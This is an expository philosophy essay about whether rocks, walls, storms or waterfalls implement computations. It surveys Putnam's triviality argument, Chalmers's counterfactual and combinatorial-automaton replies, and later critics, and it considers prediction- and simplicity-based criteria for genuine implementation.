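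The objection is harder to sustain because we also group physically different states together in ordinary computers. In a single machine, a 1 might be an electric charge in the memory and a magnetised spot on the disk. Putnam's *a* is suspicious because nobody could have listed its members without knowing the rock's history, whereas an engineer can say beforehand which charges and magnetised spots will count as a 1. That is a complaint about how we arrived at the grouping, and an objector would still have to explain why it matters to whether the rock is computing.

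Another objection is that Putnam's states vary with time, so that the same condition of the rock could count as A at one moment and B at another. Chalmers says this is a misreading. The clock times only pick out certain total states, and the collection of those states stays fixed. Similarly, "everyone who was in the café at noon" still describes the same people after they have gone home. If something restored the rock at midnight to a total state it had been in at 12:02:30, it would be in state a again.

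The objection is stronger against Copeland's wall, where a register can be one patch now and another patch later. Putnam labels total states of the object, so he doesn't need to move a register from one place to another.

### How much of WordStar is in the wall?

If the simple mapping account is right, Putnam's proof shows that every object implements every automaton without inputs, at least if the object never repeats a total state. According to *Computation in Context* (2024), most philosophers consider that account untenable, despite its attractions.

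WordStar, however, takes input, and what it does next depends on which key someone presses. The theorem covers only automata without inputs, so it doesn't establish that Searle's wall is running WordStar. Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, also separates whether a physical system has a certain computational structure from what it computes. Even if the wall had WordStar's structure, we could still ask why its states should be about letters and documents.

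Putnam's method can provide something more limited, a mapping from the wall to a single session of a program. Suppose a typist opens WordStar and types "Dear Sir". We can treat the program and the typist together as one large machine with no inputs, since every keystroke comes from inside it. The method then maps the wall to this session, letter by letter. We could do the same for a person by including everything that reaches the senses during a day, much as Lanier added an environment to the brains in his meteor shower. A functionalist who thinks such a description captures all that matters about the person's mind can't exclude the wall by pointing out that it has no eyes or ears.

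But if the typist had typed "Dear Madam", WordStar would have displayed different words, and the mapping doesn't specify what the wall would have done. A film of the screen would match the original session just as well.

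## Do requirements about what would have happened block the argument?

A counterfactual condition is a requirement about what a system would have done if its state or input had been different. Chalmers at first thought that adding such conditions to the simple mapping account would be enough to block Putnam's argument. According to Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, this was a common opinion at the time. Chalmers's 1996 paper shows that it was wrong. Putnam's own proof fails the conditions, but Chalmers repairs it so that it meets them, and he then has to add a further requirement.

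### What the rock would have done

The simple mapping account requires only that the rock was in state a for a minute and then in state b. Chalmers requires that if the rock were in a, it would go into b, however it came to be in a, except perhaps in extraordinary surroundings. He calls this kind of requirement a strong conditional.

Putnam's rock doesn't meet this requirement. State a contains only the exact total states that the rock passed through during certain minutes, and what came next depended on outside influences. Sprevak imagines one extra photon hitting the rock, or the Sun being a centimetre further away. Either change could have sent the rock into total states that Putnam never labelled, so b would not necessarily have followed.

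In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz objects that real computers don't support counterfactuals in all surroundings either, since a PC stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field. This is a good reason not to demand perfect reliability, and Sprevak expects the right standard to vary with context. But a PC runs the same program in a warm room or a cold one, whereas Putnam's mapping covers only the circumstances that actually occurred.

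The rock also has nothing corresponding to rules that the run didn't use. Putnam labels only the states that the rock was in, so if the automaton has a rule C → D and the run never reaches C, no state of the rock counts as C. Someone might say that the rock obeys the rule anyway, because it was never in C without going on to D. In that sense, every dragon in Belgium pays its taxes. To exclude such empty truths, Chalmers revises the definition:

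A physical system implements an automaton without inputs if its physical states can be mapped onto all the automaton's states so that, for every rule P → Q, being in a physical state that maps to P would cause the system to enter one that maps to Q.

Putnam had answered a slightly different objection in his book. On one well-known theory of causation, a causes b only if b would not have happened without a. Judging this requires asking what would happen in the possible situations most similar to the actual one, and Putnam complained that "similar" is hopelessly vague. Chalmers replies that his condition covers all, or perhaps most, of the situations in which the system is in a, so it doesn't depend on similarity. The law of gravity likewise covers any two bodies with mass. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, nobody would call that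 a law.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows that an object needs only two parts, a clock and a dial, to meet these conditions. The clock reliably goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. The dial can take any of several settings and stays wherever someone puts it. We can write [i,j] for the object's condition when the clock is in state i and the dial is at setting j. As time passes, i goes up and j stays the same.

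Now take an automaton with the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. If it starts in A, it never reaches C or D. We can label the object's states like this:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | [1,1]: A | [2,1]: B | [3,1]: A | [4,1]: B |
| Dial at 2 | [1,2]: C | [2,2]: D | [3,2]: A | [4,2]: B |

Suppose the dial is actually at 1, so only the top row happens. The bottom row describes what would have happened if the dial had been at 2, and it supplies the missing states. State A of the automaton corresponds to "[1,1] or [3,1] or [3,2]". From each of those three states, the object would next go into a state labelled B in any weather, because the clock is reliable. C leads to D and D leads to A, as the rules require.

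The same method works for every automaton without inputs. We start with the dial at 1 and follow the automaton's rules along the row. If some states haven't come up, we begin a new row with one of them and follow the rules again. Each row adds at least one new state, so an automaton with *n* states needs at most *n* dial settings.

The right-hand edge of the grid is a minor problem, since nothing follows [4,1]. Chalmers avoids it by assuming that the clock never runs out of new states, which he thinks is realistic for most continuous physical systems.

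Clocks and dials are common. Chalmers suggests that marks on a rock could serve as a dial and that radioactive decay might provide a clock. Sprevak says almost every system we care about has both, and that we could put a wristwatch inside any that doesn't. So a rock with a wristwatch in it satisfies the strengthened definition for every automaton without inputs. One such automaton is WordStar and the typist taken together, if we describe them as a single series of undivided states.

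Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong way to describe a mind. Each state of such a machine has exactly one successor, so the machine can only follow a path until it enters a loop. Paths may join but never branch. He thinks a person could have functioned differently if events had gone differently, even if the person's actual path is fated. A wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence as someone's life, but it would not be a cognitive system.

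One might object that a person who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed can still have a mind. Chalmers answers that this person's brain can still take inputs, if we count them at the optic nerve or the visual cortex instead of at the eye. Those inputs happen not to arrive, but stimulating the visual cortex would change the person's internal state.

### A device that remembers its inputs

A clock and a dial can't by themselves imitate an automaton that takes inputs, because the clock does the same thing whatever the input is. If the automaton should go to one state after a 7 and another after a 9, the clock will be in the same state either way, and that state would need two labels.

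Chalmers removes the difficulty by adding an input memory, a part that enters a different state for each possible sequence of inputs. It could keep a list of the inputs or be a tape recorder. He proves that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton with the same input–output behaviour.

His example is again the prime tester and the idle machine, which both always output zero. Suppose the tester handles numbers up to 100 and takes one division per step, with blank inputs while it works. We can attach a list of past inputs to the idle machine and label the list as follows:

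| Inputs on the list | Output | State of the prime tester |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | Dividing 9 by 2 |
| 9, blank | 0 | Dividing 9 by 3 |
| 9, blank, blank | 0 | Factor found |
| 7 | 0 | Dividing 7 by 2 |
| 7, blank | 0 | No factor found |

The idle machine does no division, but any other input number would have produced a different list with the correct label. Further dial settings can represent any states that the tester can't reach from its starting state, as in the grid. The idle machine therefore satisfies every strong conditional for testing primes. Chalmers finds this "quite counterintuitive" but accepts that the definition implies it.

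Requiring that the states we label make a difference to what the machine does would exclude too much. It would rule out the list, since nothing on the list affects the output. But it would also rule out the real prime tester, whose calculation doesn't affect its output because it always outputs zero, and we don't want to deny that it tests primes. Chalmers leaves open whether some subtler requirement of causal relevance would work.

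A rock still doesn't count as a mind, but the construction restores Putnam's conclusion that functionalism reduces to behaviourism. If two people would behave identically in all circumstances, and each carries a video camera and a dial, they implement the same automata. A functionalist who relies on these automata would have to say the two people are mentally alike, even if their brains work very differently.

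It also seems to let in Block's giant lookup table, which stores a suitable response to every possible series of inputs. Any real table would have a last entry, and the automaton's rules would fail there. Chalmers doubts that this rules out the table, because a human life also ends. Even if only an infinite table qualified, he would be troubled by the implication that it was as conscious as a person.

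### Machines whose states have parts

Chalmers blames these results on treating a system's whole condition as one undivided state. He replaces the finite-state automaton with a combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of separate parts, [S¹, S², ..., Sⁿ], each with a limited number of possible values. The rules determine each part's next value from any inputs and the current values of all the parts, though often only a few neighbours matter. The parts might represent squares on a Turing machine's tape or neurons in a brain.

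A physical system implements one of these automata only if each part of the automaton has its own region of the system. The strong conditionals must also hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur. An automaton with three parts that can each be 0 or 1 has eight combinations.

These automata can't compute anything that ordinary finite-state automata can't, because we could treat the eight combinations as eight undivided states. They differ in requiring the physical system to have a separate region for each part of the state. Without that requirement, we could define "the first part is 1" as any condition of the whole object that maps to a combination beginning with 1, and the earlier tricks would work again.

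The input memory fails when each part of the automaton must correspond to a separate region of the object. Suppose the automaton's first part always copies its second, so that if the second part is now 1, the first must be 1 at the next step. Suppose also that each region of the object keeps its own list of inputs. When an input I arrives, the first region's list changes from *a* to *aI*, whatever is in the second region. If the second part was 1, *aI* has to count as 1. But if the second part had been 0, the first region would still have contained *aI*, which would then have to count as 0, and no mapping can give it both labels.

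Chalmers does find a way to cheat by having each region record the contents of every region as well as the input, so that [*a*, *b*, *c*] becomes [*abcI*, *abcI*, *abcI*]. The first region now contains a record of *b*, so its label can depend on what state the second part was in. This works for every combination because the new records differ whenever any of the old ones did.

The trouble is that every record becomes at least three times longer at each step. If each region starts with a single binary digit, and we ignore the space needed for inputs, the records grow like this:

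| Step | Digits in each record | Possible records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 512 |
| 3 | 27 | About 134 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2^59,049 |
| 100 | 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47 | 2^(3^100) |

After 168 steps, each record would have more digits than the observable universe has atoms (roughly 10^80). With *n* parts, the record becomes *n* times longer at each step. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, so the records for an automaton with one part per neuron would exceed 10^80 digits in eight steps.

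A genuine implementation avoids this growth because its regions already affect one another as the rules describe. If the second region sets the first to the right value, the first doesn't need to store the history of the whole system. Chalmers argues that a false implementation lacks these connections, so each region must be sensitive to the earlier values of all the others. He concludes that no realistic object could implement a complex combinatorial automaton by this trick.

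This account also gives him another way to describe the paralysed person. Even without inputs, a combinatorial automaton has internal structure that a clock and a dial lack. Many facts such as "if this neuron had been in a different state, that one would have responded differently" remain true of the person's brain. For the same reason, a rock with a wristwatch in it no longer counts as WordStar and the typist if the description assigns each memory cell its own physical part.

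### Two flaws that Chalmers concedes

The impossibly large systems still satisfy the definition. Chalmers thinks they shouldn't count as implementations, because they have the wrong causal structure, and he suggests two repairs. One is to require a uniform causal mechanism beneath each of the automaton's rules, instead of the unrelated cases in the false implementation. The other is to require causal relevance, as he considered doing for the input memory. He doesn't work out either repair in detail.

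How much this matters to functionalists depends on how strong their claim is. If the right computation produces a mind only because of the actual laws of nature, a system that those laws rule out has no bearing on which systems have minds. If the right computation produces a mind by logical necessity, the giant system would have a mind too. Chalmers mentions that one could accept this, on the grounds that a system so enormous contains every computation, as Borges's imaginary library contains every book.

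The definition may also be too strict. Many computers use virtual memory, which can move an item of data between physical locations while keeping track of where it is, so the item has no fixed region of its own. Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition in which the computer implements a more complicated automaton that includes this tracking, and that automaton has a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one. Sprevak adds that a device could store different parts of its state as different radio frequencies in the same region of space. So computation doesn't require separate regions, but unless the definition requires the parts to be independent in some way, Putnam's method works again.

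### Can the critics bring the wall back?

Copeland proved that a wall can match almost any specification, then tried to exclude the wall by accepting only "honest" labelling schemes. An honest scheme must not be written after the fact, and it must make the right counterfactuals true. In a 1998 paper about walls and other ordinary objects, Scheutz argues against Copeland that Putnam's construction can pass both tests for an automaton with inputs.

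Scheutz divides the wall into an interior and a boundary, and a period of time into shorter and shorter intervals, so that the wall can always finish, however long the input is. The boundary's state during each interval counts as the next input symbol, and the interior counts as being in whichever state the automaton would then be in. Scheutz says this labelling isn't done after the fact, because the rule refers to the next symbol, whatever it may be. He says the counterfactual test is "vacuously satisfied", because the labels are defined only for one particular string of inputs.

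Suppose the string is 0, 1, 1. The state of the boundary during the second interval counts as 1. If we had chosen the string 0, 0, 1, the same state would have counted as 0, although nothing about the wall would have changed. The wall isn't responding to the input. Scheutz may have shown that Copeland's wording is too loose, but Chalmers's strong conditionals rule out this sort of vacuous success. Scheutz thinks the example shows that we need a better theory of implementation, not that Searle was right about the wall.

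Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a later argument by Scheutz (2001) that the more important problem is how we may group physical states. Without restrictions on grouping, Scheutz says, a simple physical system might count as implementing a very complex computation. The clock and dial example supports his argument, because we grouped the states [1,1], [3,1] and [3,2] only because the automaton needed three places for A, and the counterfactual conditions did not stop us.

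*Triviality Arguments Against Functionalism* (2009) discusses and extends arguments by Hinckfuss, Putnam and others, according to Godfrey-Smith's summary of his article in *Online Papers*. Sprevak reports that Godfrey-Smith reaches Chalmers's result about input memories under even weaker conditions, so a system with the right behaviour may not need a tape recorder to record its inputs.

Godfrey-Smith also considers replacing a system's transducers while leaving the control system inside unchanged. Transducers are the outer layer that turns events in the surroundings into internal signals and internal signals into behaviour. If almost any complex interior already matches the automaton for a human mind, then a bucket of water lacks only a suitable outer layer. That would be uncomfortable for functionalists, who think that what goes on inside matters. But it wouldn't show that an actual bucket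 has a mind, because it doesn't have that layer.

Godfrey-Smith and Chalmers disagree about how many combinations of its parts' states a combinatorial automaton must get right. Chalmers has argued that any physical state that counts as a value of one part must work properly alongside any physical state that counts as a value of another. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is too strict for anything that ages, because a brain needn't work properly with some parts in a condition typical of infancy and others in one typical of old age. This seems right, so the definition has to excuse some combinations, but excusing too many would make false implementations easier. Godfrey-Smith believes functionalists can resist triviality, but only by giving up some of their popular claims about how independent functional descriptions are of what underlies them.

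Sprevak finds three shortcomings in Chalmers's account. The first is that it isn't general enough. Chalmers says we can translate any computing machine into a combinatorial automaton. Sprevak agrees that the translation can reproduce a machine's inputs and outputs, but denies that it captures how the machine works. A Turing machine separates its control unit from the data on its tape, and to get from square 1 to square 15,000 it must pass over every square in between. In the translation, the control unit and the tape become entries in one long list, and the next state can depend directly on any entry. We could add these restrictions to the definition, but other designs would need different and incompatible additions. Egan (2012) similarly objects that computational models in cognitive science typically don't satisfy Chalmers's notion of implementation. This lack of generality is a serious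 problem for a general theory of computing, but it doesn't support the claim that a wall runs programs. A functionalist needs only one class of automata that suffice for minds and that ordinary objects don't implement.

Sprevak's second complaint is that nobody has explained what a mapping is. If mappings depended on minds, we would be explaining minds using something that already involved them. If a mapping is a relation between physical and mathematical objects, the account seems to require that mathematical objects exist, which many philosophers dispute. As Sprevak acknowledges, the unexplained notion of mapping is also a problem well beyond theories of implementation.

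Sprevak's third criticism, that the account fails to block triviality, concerns ordinary objects directly. He first shows that replacing undivided states with lists only changes the notation, unless the parts must be independent. For example, we can code the list [1, 2, 1] as the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and recover the list by factorising. Whether the account blocks triviality therefore depends on what makes parts of a physical system independent, and Sprevak argues that occupying separate regions isn't enough.

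By Putnam's proof, each of three neighbouring patches of a wall matches any automaton we like over a given period. Sprevak treats whatever happens at the borders as signals passing between the patches, and labels those events as needed. The patches then go through the right sequence of combined states, and each part of the automaton has its own patch. He says that giving these transitions counterfactual force "is not hard", but doesn't show how.

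It looks hard to make an ordinary wall satisfy the strong conditionals. Suppose again that the first patch should copy the second. If the second patch had been in a state that counts as 0 instead of 1, the first would have had to end up in a different state. A clock in the first patch wouldn't ensure this, because it would have ticked on regardless. A complete record of what crosses the border might, but the false implementation tripled in size at every step because its regions recorded one another's records. So Sprevak's construction gives an ordinary wall the right history for one run, but he hasn't shown that the wall could also satisfy the strong conditionals. The systems that do satisfy them by trickery are Chalmers's giants, which could never exist.

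Shagrir accepts that Chalmers's theory excludes rocks. Shagrir's counterexamples are electronic circuits designed to run two complex automata at once, which raise the separate question of how many minds such a device would have.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) claims only that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a particular program, not the complete automaton. This weaker claim doesn't require a clock, dial, input memory or growing records. But it threatens functionalism only if a trace is enough for experience, which Chalmers denies.

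## Does it matter that the interpretation predicts nothing?

To map a storm or a rock onto a program's trace, an interpreter must first find out what the object did and work out what the program does. So somebody has already done the calculation by the time anyone can say that the rock has finished it. Many people think this is what's wrong with the triviality argument, since a real computer gives its users answers they didn't have to supply.

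### Eight seconds of rain

Suppose a machine computes the square root of 41, which is about 6.403, in binary. One of its memory cells shows the digits after the point, one at each step, and its trace over the first eight steps is 01100111. A sensor in a storm records 1 for each second of heavy rain and 0 for each second of light rain. Over eight seconds, it records 10110010.

We read the storm as the memory cell by using the same kind of exclusive-or key that turned Lanier's raindrop positions into a program, but here the storm's successive readings stand for a machine's successive states.

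| | Digits |
|---|---|
| First storm's readings | 10110010 |
| Trace we want | 01100111 |
| Key (readings ⊕ trace) | 11010101 |
| Second storm's readings | 00011100 |
| Second storm, read with the same key | 11001001 |

A reading of 1 counts as 0 in the first second and as 1 in the third. The simple mapping account allows this as long as the storm's complete physical state is different each second, because the labels then apply to those complete states rather than to the readings.

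The key decodes the first storm perfectly, but it's as long as the trace, and we needed the whole trace to write it. It decodes the second storm as 11001001, which is wrong for the square root of 41. It's easy to find a meaning for eight digits, though. These happen to be the first eight binary digits of π, so someone could claim that the second storm was computing π instead.

The interpretation doesn't predict the first storm's ninth reading, because the key has no ninth digit. If that reading is 1, we can count it as 1 by adding a 0 to the key, or as 0 by adding a 1. The next digit of the square root is 0, but we have to calculate that ourselves before we can extend the key to match. Interpreting a million seconds of rain this way would require a million-digit key.

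### What a calculator does instead

Suppose someone types 487 × 912 into a pocket calculator and the display shows 444144. To read it, they need to know which shape stands for which digit. The manufacturer settled this before selling the calculator, and nobody had to know the answer to any multiplication to do so. The same ten shapes work for all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers.

In *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, Schweizer (2012) separates useful interpretations from useless ones by whether they predict anything. A computation is useful when we can read off a result that we didn't already build into the mapping. He says that interpretations of single runs after the event have no practical value because we already know the outcome.

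The test is whether anyone could write the mapping without having the answers, and with the storm nobody could. The user doesn't have to learn anything, so a calculator still adds when a child who already knows the answer types 2 + 2. It would also add if somebody left it running in a drawer.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) similarly distinguishes memorizing from knowing. A system memorizes if its description grows with the number of outputs it produces, and it knows if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number of them. The storm's key grows by one digit per second, so it is clearly memorizing. But Choi's standard is too strict a test of computation. A circuit that adds two numbers needs more components to handle longer numbers, so by Choi's definition it doesn't know addition, even though it computes sums.

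Schweizer himself doesn't think usefulness determines whether a computation is real. Even a good machine handles only some of the possible inputs. A six-digit calculator, for example, can't add a million to a million. He asks how many unused inputs a genuine implementation must be able to handle ("One, two, twenty million?") and regards a single run on one input as the limiting case.

Schweizer also gives an example of an unreliable run, based on Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. In Schweizer's version, the man tosses a coin at every step and obeys the rule only if it lands heads. If it lands heads every time, he has carried out the procedure, although nobody could have relied on him to do so. This seems right, but it doesn't support the claim that a storm runs a program. The Chinese symbols had their meanings before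 the man started tossing the coin, so a reader can still learn the answer from his slip of paper.

### Labels written too late

Copeland's 1996 definition of computing addresses the complaint about hindsight by requiring an honest labelling scheme, which rules out labels written after the fact. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, take this to mean that someone must be able to specify the scheme before the object operates and know that it will fit.

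The storm's key plainly fails. But it would be odd if whether something computes depended on when somebody wrote down the labels. Suppose a man guesses the night before the storm that the key will be 11010101. He has one chance in 256 of being right, and if he is, his key isn't after the fact, although the storm is no different. Campbell and Yang's reading excludes his key because he was only guessing. It doesn't exclude the key of a perfect weather forecaster, who could know all eight readings the day before and write the key then.

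An interpretation made after the fact can also be valid. If archaeologists dug up an unfamiliar calculating device and worked out its code centuries after its last calculation, nobody would conclude that it had never calculated anything.

The main problem with the key is that every digit depends on this storm and this trace, whether a forecaster writes it on Monday or a meteorologist writes it on Wednesday. So it would be better to restrict what the mapping contains, or how much of the computation it does.

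### A waterfall that plays chess

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers a natural waterfall such as Niagara and a finite number *n* of states that the water might start in. If the laws of physics are reversible, no two starting states lead to the same final state, so the starting states s₁, s₂, ..., sₙ lead to *n* different final states t₁, t₂, ..., tₙ.

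For any rule σ that rearranges the numbers from 1 to *n*, we can label each starting state sᵢ with *i* and the final state tᵢ with σ(*i*). Under these labels, the waterfall always goes from *i* to σ(*i*). The rule could represent a chess program, with some numbers standing for positions and others for good replies, and the waterfall would then play chess.

This mapping is better than the storm's key in that it covers all *n* starting states, not just the one that occurred. If the water had started in s₇ instead of s₃, the label on its final state would still have been correct. A counterfactual condition on inputs and outputs therefore doesn't rule the mapping out.

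Aaronson points out that anyone using the waterfall to choose a chess move would have to translate the position into a starting state, let the water fall, and translate the final state back into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the translating program would have to solve the chess problem itself. More exactly, he conjectures that for any chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. He hasn't proved this, and a proof would presumably require detailed knowledge of how waterfalls behave.

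The same test rules out Chalmers's idle machine, which met the counterfactual conditions for testing primes just by keeping a list of its inputs. The machine only records which numbers it received, so whoever labels the list has to work out that 7 is prime and 9 isn't.

A defender of the waterfall could write its final states in a code that already includes the chess moves, so that reading them takes no effort. Aaronson replies that computer scientists must always choose how to write down a problem before asking how hard it is. If people wrote every whole number as a product of primes, finding its prime factors would be trivial, but nobody would call this a discovery about factoring. Likewise, someone who builds the chess moves into the description of the water is describing more than a waterfall.

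Computer scientists also restrict translations between problems. They call a problem "complete" for a class if it's in the class and a translating program lets them use a solution to it to solve every other problem there. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the translating program may be as powerful as P itself, *every* problem in P is complete, because the translator can solve the original problem by itself. So computer scientists use a weaker translator, usually one with very little memory. Aaronson suggests the same rule for waterfalls, so that we could claim two computations are equivalent only if we could show it using a method too weak to do either of them.

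The weakness of this reply is that such classes describe how difficulty grows as a problem gets bigger, for example as the chessboard does. Perfect play on an ordinary board would take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which is a huge but fixed number, and one afternoon in the life of one brain is also a single finite case. Aaronson acknowledges that this objection applies to all arguments of this type, and answers that growth rates have usually been a good guide in practice. His answer is reassuring about chess programs, but whether a particular storm has a mind isn't a question about growth rates.

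His argument also leaves open whether some liquid might do useful work. In reservoir computing, engineers feed inputs into a complicated system and train only a simple device that reads its states. Kirby (2009) argues that this gives the debate about Putnam and Searle a vivid new context. If the simple device, trained on some inputs, gives the right answers for new ones but can't do so without the liquid, the liquid is contributing something. Researchers can run similar tests on neural networks by varying how flexible a mapping they allow.

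### Counting the length of the mapping

The other proposal is to admit only simple mappings. *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse 2019) treats an interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps the system's physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to things we could do to the system, such as pressing a button. Together they must get the counterfactuals right. Millhouse then ranks rival interpretations by their Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. A very short program can produce a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the shortest program that produces the results of a million coin tosses is almost never much shorter than the list of results.

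But length alone isn't enough. The digits of the square root of 41 also come from a short program, so we could replace the storm's key with the rule "ignore the rain and write down the next digit of the square root". This rule never runs out, and it works for every storm. Manheim makes a similar point with whole numbers in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*. If we let the number *n* stand for the *n*th step of any program we like, the series 1, 2, 3 and so on "implements" that program, but we had to run the program elsewhere to find out what each number stood for.

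Millhouse's criterion can handle this because it compares the length of the mapping with the complexity of the machine. He suggests in *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) that "relative simplicity" might be a better name for it. A mapping that ignores the rain has to contain the whole program for square roots, so the rain doesn't make the mapping any shorter.

A reader commenting on Manheim's post suggests expressing this as a ratio. Let *b* be a record of what a brain did in one second, and *s* a record of a sandstorm. Write K(*b*) for the length of the shortest program that prints *b*, and K(*b*|*s*) for the length of the shortest program that prints *b* when given *s*. If K(*b*|*s*) / K(*b*) is close to 0, *s* contains nearly all the information needed to print *b*, and if it's close to 1, *s* contains almost none. We'd expect a ratio very near 1 for an ordinary sandstorm.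 No program can calculate these lengths exactly in every case, but an estimate would be enough to tell a ratio near 0 from one near 1.

### Real patterns

The philosophical idea behind this goes back to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). Dennett wanted to know in what sense beliefs are real, and he began with grids of 900 dots. A printer produced each grid by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and random errors spoiled some grids more than others. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 binary digits. If there are few errors, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of exceptions takes far fewer. The worst grid has so many exceptions that listing them makes the message no shorter.

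For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it dot by dot, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He connects this with prediction, since nothing is predictable where there is no pattern. We predict what people will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and we couldn't do this if their behaviour were random.

By this standard, the square root of 41 isn't a real pattern in our storm. We could describe the readings as "the digits of the square root, altered by this key", but the key is as long as the readings. The warming rock does contain a real pattern. Its temperature rises one degree at a time, and that description is short and lets us guess the next temperature. But this pattern has nothing to do with word processing.

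McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that we can't sort patterns into real and unreal in this way. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern we choose and a remainder, just as the storm is the sum of the trace and the key. Scientists often accept patterns that leave a large remainder. Measurements of sea level fit an ellipsoid, about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. The same measurements contain smaller hills and valleys due to gravity, and even smaller ones due to tides and winds. McAllister concludes that if any pattern in the data is real, all of them are.

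McAllister's examples show that a single set of data can contain several real patterns, and that a large remainder doesn't disqualify any of them. They don't seem to show that all patterns are equal. Someone who fitted the ellipsoid to half the oceans could make a good rough prediction of sea levels in the other half, but fitting the square root of 41 to eight seconds of rain wouldn't help anyone predict the ninth. McAllister considers this kind of test, along with economy of description, and thinks neither is sufficient, but the storm's key fails both.

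A different worry is that a simplicity test might exclude ordinary computers. Joslin's 2006 paper *Real Realization* describes cases where one machine implements another by running a program. According to Millhouse, Joslin thought that features such as virtual memory make the mappings between the two machines very complicated. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity. His reply is plausible because a mapping can use the computer's own record of where its data is instead of listing every move the data makes.

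Joslin also imagined a harmless computer virus that calculates digits of π for a few steps on one computer, then carries its results to the next. Millhouse thinks his criterion would count the calculation on each computer as real, since nothing about it is unusual except that it moves between computers.

### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language we write it in. Kolmogorov showed that switching general-purpose programming languages can lengthen the shortest description by no more than a fixed amount, however long the data is. But that amount could be enormous. Someone could invent a language in which a single word stands for a ten-million-digit key, and in that language the mapping from a certain storm to a certain brain would have a very short description.

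Dennett has a good answer to a similar trick, in which we give each of his grids a one-letter name and send the letter instead of 900 digits. A system with a name for every possible 900-dot grid would need names as long as the grids. Likewise, there are 256 possible eight-digit binary keys, so it takes eight binary digits to specify one. The inventor of the special language has only moved the key from the message into the dictionary, and will need a new dictionary for the next storm.

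This answer works well if we have to interpret many storms, but it's less decisive for a single storm, because then we never need another dictionary. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) argues more generally that any correlation between simplicity and generalisation depends on interpretation, because simplicity is a matter of form and generalisation is a matter of function. A functionalist could insist on one of the ordinary languages, but would need to explain why a mind should depend on that choice.

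Simplicity also comes in degrees. Millhouse accepts that implementation does too, and he considers versions with a cut-off without endorsing any of them. This isn't a problem for an engineer, but it's awkward for anyone who thinks there must be a definite answer to whether a thing is conscious. They must either set a precise threshold or accept that a thing can be slightly conscious. Some people would use simplicity to decide how much each mind counts, but we still wouldn't know which minds exist.

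### Lanier's alien

Lanier warns against relying only on the human perspective, since an alien might see asteroids acting and people doing nothing. Even on Earth, he doubts that an intelligent bacterium would easily notice a person as a single thing. We might look to it like slow storms moving into its surroundings.

He's right that what humans notice is a poor test of what exists. Dennett agrees that creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns we miss, and he thinks those patterns are there all along. In Dennett's example, we take one of the noisier grids, cut its 900 digits into groups of four and rewrite each group as a single symbol. The bars are then almost impossible for us to see, although the data is the same.

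An interpretation can seem natural to someone who hasn't found a pattern. Imagine an alien to whom the key 11010101 seems as obvious as counting does to us, so that it reads the first eight seconds of rain as the first eight digits of the square root of 41. We can ask it for the ninth digit before it has seen the ninth reading or done any arithmetic. If it can't answer, its sense of what is natural hasn't revealed anything about the storm, whereas a bacterium that learned to treat people as single things would get better at predicting where their hands went next. If the alien always answers correctly, storm after storm, we'd have to take it seriously, but we'd also want to know whether it was getting the answers from the rain or working them out in its head.

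### A computation that nobody can read

Computers can work on encrypted data. As a simplified example, suppose you want a stranger to add 25 and 17 without learning either number. You add the secret numbers 300 and 500 to them, and send 325 and 517. The stranger sends back 842, and you subtract 800 to get 42. To someone who doesn't know the secret numbers, 842 could stand for almost any sum.

This version is a bit of a cheat, because adding 300 to 500 is as much work as the original sum. But cryptographers have devised fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run any program on encrypted data. The key has a fixed length, and decrypting a result takes no more work after a long program than after a short one. The computer does nearly all the work, but anyone without the key sees what looks like noise.

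If a functionalist thinks an ordinary simulation of a brain would have a mind, it's hard to see why encrypting the simulation should remove that mind. It would be even stranger if the mind disappeared when someone in another building lost the key. So a system can't need observers who can actually make predictions from it in order to compute. Dennett's definition is consistent with this, because a short description of the machine's states exists even if nobody can find it. Storms differ from the encrypted simulation because nearly all of them have no such description.

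The toy version raises a harder problem. If you forget your secrets, nothing about 842 makes 42 the answer. Secrets of 300 and 400 would have given 142, and that reading is just as simple. Most fully homomorphic methods avoid this problem because the computer also holds a public key that is tied to only one secret key. But in the toy case, the only reason to say that the stranger was adding 25 and 17 is that you started with those numbers, and a test of simplicity doesn't take into account where the numbers came from.

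### Useless isn't the same as absent

The predictive reply is a very good defence of cognitive science against the charge that its claims are uninformative. A psychologist who proposes an algorithm for mental arithmetic can predict which sums will take people longer and which mistakes they'll make. Nobody can predict anything about gravel by saying it runs the same algorithm. So the claim about the brain is informative even if, in some permissive sense, gravel computes too.

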